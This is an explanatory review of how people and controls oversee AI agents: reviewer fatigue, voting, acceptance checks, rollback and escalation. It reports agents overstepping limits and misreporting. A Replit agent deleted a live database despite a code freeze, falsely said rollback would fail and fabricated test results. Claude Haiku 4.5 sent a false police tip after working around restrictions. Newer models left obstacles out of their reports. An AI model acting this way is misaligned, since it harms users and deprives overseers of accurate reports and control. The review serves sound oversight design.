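The better agent causes two and a half times as much unnoticed harm. It also looks much better than it is, because the company only knows about the errors its checks catch, and those fell from 9 to 2.5. A manager who reads these figures might well decide the invoices need even less checking.

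The bookkeeper would still have to catch at least 80% of the new agent's errors to keep it from doing more unnoticed harm than the old one. Halving the error rate can increase unnoticed harm only if the reviewer used to catch more than half of the errors. If a reviewer caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the better agent would reduce unnoticed harm even if all checking stopped. The danger is therefore greatest for companies whose checking used to be good.

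The fall from 90% to 50% is an assumption. A decline would follow from Bainbridge's account, in which operators stop monitoring a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. But measuring how steep the decline is would require testing the same reviewers with agents of different accuracy, which none of the studies above did.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim than that oversight is difficult. They argue that it harms the people who do it, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument rests on four premises:

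1. Agents choose their own steps, so no test can cover every failure in advance, and people have to judge actions while the agent is running.
2. Judging actions well takes sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill at the task itself.
3. Long use of automated systems weakens these abilities.
4. Developers design agents around speed and finished tasks, not around what a reviewer needs, so current agents make the decline worse.

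The limits of testing are a good reason to check agents during a run, but the check doesn't have to come from a person. In Anthropic's experiment, software caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell's team answers a similar objection by arguing that laws and safety frameworks already require human oversight, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs is bound to fail sometimes. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that a person is a better check than software for a particular kind of action.

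Bainbridge's evidence on attention and skill supports the second premise well. The third premise combines tiredness, which sets in within a session, with loss of skill, which takes much longer. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% suggests tiredness. The best evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI support had dropped by about 6% three months after they began using it.

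That study measured a loss in real work, but the clinicians were using AI to help them look for tumors rather than supervising an agent. Other evidence is weaker. A study of 666 people linked heavy use of AI tools to lower critical thinking scores, but the participants rated themselves, and people who think less critically may use AI more. Mitchell's team also cites a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and calls this initial evidence. None of these studies followed people who oversaw agents for months.

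The slogan is also too broad. A bookkeeper who recalculates a payment from the contract is practicing the skill that oversight needs, so it would be more accurate to say that passive approval, such as only clicking "approve", degrades the overseer. The Claude Code figures are mixed evidence even for that narrower claim, because experienced users interrupted the agent more often. However, about 17% of the interruptions had little to do with oversight and happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

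Mitchell's team suggests, without demonstrating it, that the decline could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, tired reviewers would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The same problem could arise with any measure that drifts from its purpose.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection critics might raise that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but experienced Claude Code users' switch from approving actions to interrupting the agent looks like some kind of adaptation.

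Lost skill would matter most in an emergency. Some engineers want agents to respond first when a computer system breaks down and to call a person only if they can't fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that an agent will sometimes make the breakdown worse before anyone gets involved. The person who takes over would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's failed repairs. This prediction matches Bainbridge's point that someone who takes over from a failing machine needs more skill than usual.

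### Twice the output without more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that doubled its output with AI, where any serious damage from thin review should show up. The company's chief technology officer set the doubling goal in June 2025, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

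| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not explain the whole increase. Based on comparisons of each developer before and after adopting the tools, AI accounts for a rise of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and its causes can't be separated using the data.

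While human review declined, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. These results are evidence against the idea that less human review soon leads to obvious failures. Automated review may have caught some of the problems that people no longer looked for.

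But a revert happens only after someone has noticed a problem, traced it to a particular change and decided to undo it. Undiscovered security holes don't cause reverts, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones. The number of reverts, like the number of errors the bookkeeper catches in the invoice example, can fall because there are fewer errors or because fewer people are looking for them. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

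The study also suggests that review declined because reviewers were overloaded, rather than because they especially trusted AI. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received slightly more comments.

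Data from 224 organizations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) partly support this. People in these organizations reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. But reviewers' attention to changes made without AI also fell. By June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had dropped to 46% of the early 2024 level for these changes and to 36% for AI-assisted ones.

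### The cost of too little reliance

Checking everything has drawbacks too. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they made every decision themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that operators often neglect some automated aids and rely too much on others.

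Suppose the invoice agent improves until only 1 payment in 2,000 is wrong, a wrong payment costs €500 to fix, and the bookkeeper catches 90% of errors. Each check saves about 23 cents on average. If a check takes five minutes at €30 an hour, it costs €2.50, so the company spends about eleven times what it saves. It would do better to spend that time on large or unusual payments, although choosing which ones to check also takes time.

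Warnings can direct a reviewer's attention, but people may ignore them if too many are false, a problem that Parasuraman and Riley identified. Suppose a program flags 95% of wrong payments and 5% of correct ones. If 1 payment in 100 is wrong, 1,000 payments produce about 10 justified warnings and 50 false ones. If the agent improves to 1 error in 200, the program produces about 5 justified warnings and still 50 false ones. The bookkeeper may then start to ignore the warnings and rely too much on the agent, although the program is as good as before.

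### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database. The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community for software entrepreneurs. Several reports allow a rough reconstruction:

1. Lemkin worked with the agent for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.
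2. He ordered a code freeze. He had also told the agent not to change code without permission, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports.
3. The agent ran commands that erased the database, without showing them to him first.
4. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work.
5. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, as Fortune (2025) reports.

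The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent produced fake data and fabricated test results.

The deletion may have been partly chance, since we can't tell from one run how often the agent would have done the same thing from the same point. SFist (2025) quotes the agent as writing that it had "panicked", but a model produces such an explanation after the event, and it isn't a record of what caused the commands. The agent's access to the live database was not chance, because it would have had the same access in another run.

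The agent's false statement about the rollback compounded the deletion. If Lemkin had given up because of it, a loss he could repair would have become permanent. He did seem to believe it at first, according to The Stack, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. He was relying on the agent for information about its own failure, and the guide would have been a better source.

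Nobody reviewed the agent's decision before it carried out the deletion. The freeze was an instruction in the agent's context, and the software still let the agent run the commands. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company then separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

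In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam.

It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In most of them, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

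Chance probably affected which site the model reached, and luckily the site treated the tip as spam. Otherwise, a detective could have spent days on it. Submitting one form was enough to cause the harm, so compounding errors aren't needed to explain it. The lack of review explains more, because no check stopped the model from sending the tip to a real police force, and then nobody noticed for about two months.

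Lemkin discovered the deletion when he returned to his project and found the data gone. Sending a false tip deletes nothing, so Anthropic could discover it only by examining records of what its models had done. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such actions during tests but doesn't make them easier to find elsewhere.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

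Few reviewers read the whole record of a run, so most depend on the agent's summary. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

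An omission of this kind can mislead even a careful reviewer. Suppose the invoice agent can't open the receiving report, compares the invoice only with the purchase order, and writes that the amounts match. The statement is true, but the bookkeeper will assume that someone has confirmed the delivery. A model can therefore behave better and still be harder to supervise if its reports leave out failures that would have helped the reviewer decide what to check. The instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Companies that use the models in their own scaffolds would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work.

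## Ways to keep errors from spreading, and where they fail

To contain an agent's errors, engineers can repeat a step and compare the answers, limit the model's choices, test a result before later steps use it, undo the damage, or ask a person. Each remedy assumes something about the errors and fails when that assumption is false. Batch-invariant computation makes output repeatable but doesn't make it correct, so it isn't one of these remedies.

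### Repeating a step and taking a vote

The simplest remedy is to run a step three times and keep the answer that at least two attempts agree on. If each attempt is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all three are right with probability $p^3$, and exactly two are right with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The vote is therefore right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3.$$

For $p=0.99$ this is about 0.9997, so the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. A task with 100 necessary steps then succeeds about 97% of the time instead of 37%, but it takes three times as many model calls.

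The scaffold has to take the vote after each step. A single run of the whole 100-step task is right 37% of the time. If the agent runs the task three times and the scaffold compares only the final results, at least two of the three runs are right only 30% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If an invoice shows only "$", the model may wrongly identify the currency as US dollars in all three attempts, and voting won't correct the error. The table shows what happens to a 100-step task at 99% step accuracy when some errors are random and the rest come from steps that the model gets wrong every time.

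| Share of errors that every attempt repeats | Success with three votes per step |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% |
| All | 37% |

More votes would hardly help. If half the errors are shared, removing every random error would raise the success rate only from 60% to 61%.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move came from a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

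The scaffold collected answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, a task of $s$ steps succeeds with probability

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

At a step accuracy of 99.9%, a million-step task has practically no chance of success without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The run used a lead of three and finished without a wrong move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

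The scaffold also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The rule helped mainly by reducing the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong.

Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt contains a strategy that allows only one right answer for each move, so code can compare votes exactly. Each call needs only a short description of the disks, not the earlier history. The errors were also nearly independent. When the model was run twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times.

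Even so, one step took 18 rounds of sampling before an answer was far enough ahead. Voting would have failed on any step where a wrong answer was more likely than the right one, which is the problem LEAD addresses. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the execution of a known strategy. They leave open which important tasks engineers can divide into steps this small.

### A calculation in 196 tool calls

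A harder test shows which errors voting removes and which it leaves. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The procedure has 64 rounds and takes 196 tool calls. The model must carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and a single wrong digit almost certainly ruins the result.

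At first, the tools did all the arithmetic exactly, and the model only had to call them in order with the right numbers. On one provider's servers, 34 of 105 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. The other 71 runs included loops, early stops and test runs that the experimenters aborted. The success rate was 62% among completed runs and 20% among all runs.

Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and took a majority vote. This copy typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$. These errors were random, and voting removed almost all of them. Most of the remaining failures came from the first copy, which passed on a wrong number or skipped a call, and correcting every calculation did not fix those runs.

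One of the first copy's errors was systematic. It skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 in seven long runs, all of which failed. Voting on complete runs could make this worse, because two runs that make the same skip on the same text, and no other mistake, produce the same wrong fingerprint and would outvote one correct run.

The scaffold also had to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the context. Without it, runs failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, thinking models did well even though the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning. This may be because a running total requires only the last number, while MD5 also requires the model to keep track of its place in a long procedure. So neither keeping nor removing earlier reasoning is safe for every agent.

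### Leaving the model fewer choices

Another approach is to let the model make fewer decisions. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of the steps, so the model can't post a payment before it has opened the receiving report. With typed output, the model fills in a form whose fields accept only certain values, such as a number for the amount and a code from a list for the currency. The scaffold rejects anything that does not fit. AWS's customer guide *Predictable task execution* recommends giving each agent one narrow job with typed output.

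Engineers can restrict plans in the same way. In *Formal-LLM* (2024), the model can choose only actions that a set of formal rules allows at each point in the plan, so it cannot produce a plan that breaks those rules. *SPA* (2026) instructs the model to write its plan as a list of typed steps and to prefer an ordinary tool over another model call whenever a tool can do the job.

In the most restrictive version, the model's only role is to write a program in advance. Engineers test the program, and the company then runs it without a model. Mandl and colleagues call this approach Compiled AI. The invoice company could handle currency conversion this way, since the calculation is the same for every invoice.

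All of these methods assume that someone knows the right steps and the allowed answers beforehand. An invoice that covers two orders does not fit a script written for one. A script also repeats its mistakes, so a rule that treats every "$" as US dollars gets every invoice in Canadian dollars wrong. Typed output can be wrong too, because "USD" is a valid currency code even when the supplier meant Canadian dollars. Adding "unknown" to the allowed answers lets the model avoid guessing, but it may guess anyway.

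*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) measured whether such constraints make agents more repeatable. Two small open-weight models each did two tasks 100 times. The tasks were to calculate expected losses on 12 loans and to classify 10 contract clauses. The scaffold fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, checked each tool's output and limited retries. The table gives the share of runs whose record exactly matched the most common one.

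| Task and model | No constraints | Constraints | Constraints and a validated plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first set of constraints significantly improved repeatability in one case, reduced it in two and made no significant difference in the fourth. The cause was the plan the model wrote before starting. The runs already used nearly the same tools in the same order and reached the same results, but one plan might contain "load_document" and another "Load Document".

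In the last column, the model had to write its plan as a list of steps and tools. The scaffold compared the list with the fixed sequence and did not run any tools until they matched. Two runs of the loan task still failed because the model did not call a tool.

Part of the improvement comes from how Dhage measured it. Once a plan had passed, the scaffold recorded a standard version instead of the model's own words, so differences in wording no longer counted. The agents also succeeded in at least 97% of runs with or without constraints, so the result is weak evidence that constraints prevent errors. It is more useful as a reason to find out which part of a run varies before trying to control it. With validation, Gemma took 41–47% longer than without any constraints, although Qwen became faster.

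### Testing a result before later steps use it

An acceptance check tests only the agent's result and leaves the agent free to choose its steps. Mandl and colleagues use this approach in their Deterministic Envelope. The agent starts from a state that the company has already accepted, such as an approved version of a program. It may then call tools in any order, and two runs may differ. Later steps may use the result only if it passes a test that engineers wrote before the run.

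In symbols, let $y$ be the result, $\pi(y)$ the properties of the result that later steps use, and $C$ the list of conditions. The check accepts the result only if the properties satisfy the conditions:

$$\text{accept } y \iff \pi(y) \models C.$$

These properties also define process equivalence. Two equivalent results always get the same verdict, but the check may also accept two results that are not equivalent if its conditions allow both.

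Long processes can chain several of these envelopes. Only an accepted result becomes the starting state for the next stretch of work. If a later stretch fails, the agent can resume from the last accepted state.

For the invoice agent, the company could require a draft payment to meet these conditions before it reaches the bookkeeper:

1. The bank account matches the company's supplier list, and the list has not changed during the run.
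2. The currency matches the supplier's contract.
3. The amount in euros equals the invoice total converted at the official rate for the invoice date.
4. The quantities match the receiving report.
5. The company has not already paid an invoice with the same number from this supplier.

Ordinary code can test all five conditions if the company stores the relevant facts as data. A run passes whether it looks up the exchange rate early or late. The draft for €65,000 fails the third condition, and the Canadian invoice that the agent treats as US dollars fails the second.

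A check catches only the errors it tests for. Without the second condition, the €9,000 payment would pass, because the third uses the rate for whichever currency the agent chose. Even with all five conditions, the check can miss errors. For example, if the receiving report lists one pallet as broken and the contract lets the company withhold payment for damaged goods, full payment would still pass because the quantities match. Seeing that a payment passed all five conditions could also make the bookkeeper less likely to read the report and catch the error.

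An agent must not be able to change the tests used to check its work. In the payment-system example from Mandl and colleagues, the agent cannot write to the acceptance tests, and one condition checks that those files are unchanged. They recommend using agents without supervision mainly where checking a result is much easier than producing it. If checking is as hard as doing the work, a person has to judge the result. If a second model judges it instead, the check itself can vary from run to run.

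The Deterministic Envelope is a proposal, and nobody has yet compared companies or projects with and without it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design with three roles. A manager chooses the next small task, an executor carries it out in a fresh context, and an auditor inspects the files or screens without permission to change them. The manager records work as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it, regardless of what the executor reports.

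With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus in every role, the design raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of computer tasks that combine several programs, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses the command line. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the rate rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, so the agent still failed more than 90% of them.

Some of these gains may come from the executor's fresh context, which removes its earlier mistakes, rather than from auditing. The auditor used the same model as the executor, so it could miss errors that both tend to make. Its advantage over ordinary self-review was that it examined the actual files and screens instead of the executor's account of them.

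### Going back to an earlier state

When prevention fails, an agent can try to repair the damage or return to a state from before it occurred. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, and a rollback restores it. That state includes the agent's context and the files it has changed.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and files at every model call. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores both from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

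A test of rollback used 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each attempt, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only keep going, and 87.8% with rollback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, rollback raised the completion rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, whereas restarting from the beginning with notes lowered it to 70.8%.

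Zhuang and colleagues made a more direct comparison using 50 runs that had already failed. They made two copies of each run's final state and told the agent in each to try a different approach. The agent recovered in 8% of cases when it could only continue and in 30% when it could roll back, so most runs still failed even with rollback.

Removing parts of the system shows why it has to restore context and files together.

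| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Does not restore the files | 43.9% |
| Does not restore the context | 65.9% |
| Does not add a note | 51.2% |

An agent whose context was rolled back without also restoring its files did worse than one that never rolled back. A likely reason is that its context no longer matched its files. A note about the failed attempt should survive the rollback, because an agent that forgets the attempt may repeat it.

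One task shows the advantage of rollback over restarting. The agent had to repair a software library and make a catalog of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. It repaired the library, then ran the catalog program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. If the agent kept going, it could not recreate them exactly. Restarting lost the repairs each time, and all 26 attempts failed. With rollback, the agent returned to the moment before the catalog step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

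This method works only if something reveals the error. In these tests, a program reported unmet requirements after every attempt. The invoice agent gets no such report when it misreads a currency, so nothing prompts it to go back. An acceptance check could provide that report.

### Payments and other actions that need more than a rollback

AgentRewind restores files in the agent's working folder, but it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. If the invoice agent has already sent €9,000 to a supplier, restoring its context removes the record of the payment from that context but does not reverse the payment, so the agent may pay again.

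Conventional software prevents duplicate payments by attaching an identifying key to each request, so that the bank ignores a repeat. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent rewrites its request after a rollback. A key that depends on the request's wording may therefore differ from the original. The invoice company could avoid this by having ordinary code build the key from the supplier and invoice number.

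After preventing a second payment, the company still needs compensation to recover the first. Compensation is a new action that offsets the old one, such as requesting a refund or deducting €2,500 from the supplier's next invoice. It works only if the other side cooperates and still has the money. A fraudster who received the payment will not return it, and no later action can make someone forget a confidential email they have read.

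Mandl and colleagues therefore choose controls according to whether an action is reversible and whether its result is easy to check.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Let the agent work freely and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review a sample or check them later |
| Irreversible | Apply a strict check before the action | Require human approval, or do not use a model |

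Drafting a payment belongs in the top row because the company can delete a draft, while sending the payment belongs in the bottom row. Separating the two steps lets the agent do most of its work freely and limits the strict check to sending.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A company that can't afford to review everything can send a person only the cases in which the agent is least confident. Suppose the agent handles a share $c$ of cases alone and gets a share $a$ of those right, while reviewers get a share $a_h$ of the remaining cases right. The reliability of the whole system is

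$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h.$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers $c$, because more cases go to review. It raises $a$ only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. This property, called discrimination, can differ greatly between agents with the same accuracy.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half of the cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test it. The target was at least 76% reliability, with enough margin to rule out a lucky result.

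On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet the same target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better (a discrimination score of 0.68, compared with 0.60). By the formula, Sonnet 5 got about 84% of its unreviewed cases right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

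The exact review rates are less reliable than the general finding. Agents' confidence scores often take only a few values, so a small change in the threshold can send many more cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and met the target only when every case went to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus's scores separated correct from incorrect answers better than those of the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target.

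A larger weakness is that no humans reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, which also meant that no threshold could make the whole system more than 90% reliable. They calculated that reviewers would need to be right at least 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5's system to meet the target, and at least 80.5% for GPT-5.4's.

Automation bias could lower reviewers' accuracy, particularly if they see the agent's answer first. The cases that reach them are also likely to be harder than average. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes measuring how often reviewers accept known machine errors and how often they wrongly change correct output. The paper is theoretical and reports no results.

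It also proposes choosing the threshold by weighing the loss from accepted errors against the cost of review and the errors it misses. Using the earlier figures, where a wrong payment costs €500 and a €2.50 check catches 90% of errors, a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds $2.50/(0.9\times500)$, or about 0.56%. Only drafts with a well-calibrated confidence above about 99.4% should therefore skip review.

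If a person reviews only the drafts in which the agent has low confidence, wrong answers given with high confidence go unchecked. For example, if a bookkeeping agent reads every bare "$" as US dollars with 99.9% confidence, the bookkeeper won't be shown any of those drafts, including the ones in other currencies.

### Sending high-stakes actions to a person

Escalation by stakes avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. AWS recommends sorting actions by risk and reversibility into three groups: those the agent performs alone, those it notifies a person about, and those that need approval first. The invoice agent might open files without telling anyone, notify the bookkeeper when it pays a small bill to a regular supplier, and ask for approval to send more than €5,000 or change a supplier's bank account.

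This puts the €9,000 payment in front of a person, but the person still has to notice the currency. Many small errors can also stay below the limit. If the agent overpays 100 invoices by €50 each, the company loses €5,000 without any request for approval.

The method assumes that the scaffold can identify a high-stakes action before it happens. If payments above €10,000 need approval and the agent misreads a €65,000 invoice as €6,500, the error lets the payment skip approval. An accidental bypass would be less likely if separate software read the invoice and the rule used the largest amount printed on it.

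If a failed payment would cost €5,000 instead of €500, the threshold in the previous calculation rises from 99.4% to 99.94%. An agent that states only a few confidence levels cannot distinguish between these two values, so it makes more sense to review all large payments and use confidence to choose which small ones to review.

### Which controls reach which errors

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find out which controls might have helped. They used an AI model, Claude, to read each run in full and trace the failure to its first error. A control counted as reaching that error if it would have detected the error and could have acted on the part of the system the error affected. Several controls could reach the same error, so the controls' shares add up to more than 100%.

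| Control | Failed runs it could reach |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence in the run | 74% |
| Goals, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files, pages or systems | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |
| Checkpoints | 1% |

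The judge ranks first because the agents often overlooked evidence they already had. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only 7 of them. To use this evidence, the judge has to read the tool results and messages that the first model ignored, not just the final answer.

Fixing the terms of the task matters partly because some runs went wrong at the start. In ten of them, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question. Voting among those agents would not have helped, since they would all have answered the wrong question.

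Checkpoints rank last because they cannot detect errors. Once something else had detected the error, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. AgentRewind reduces this problem by adding a note about the failed attempt when it restores the agent.

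An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. The agent usually changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

In the paper's main example, which comes from another set of runs, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of finding him in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A limit on permitted actions would have blocked the renaming, and a rule for stalled runs would have ended the wait. Restoring the agent's context would not have corrected the account name.

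Some errors came from the scaffold. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent with an error, and in 25 of these the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The fix is an ordinary software rule that a run ending in an error must not return an answer. Voting or better prompting would not replace this rule.

These percentages are judgments about recorded runs; nobody reran the agents with the controls added. A judge that could have seen an error might still have missed it, especially if its errors are correlated with the agent's. No people annotated the runs for comparison, but 88 runs had earlier human labels, and in 59% of those the first error Claude identified was within one step of the label. The runs were mainly question answering and programming in closed test environments. None involved an outside effect such as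 a payment, so the ranking may be quite different for agents that can spend money.
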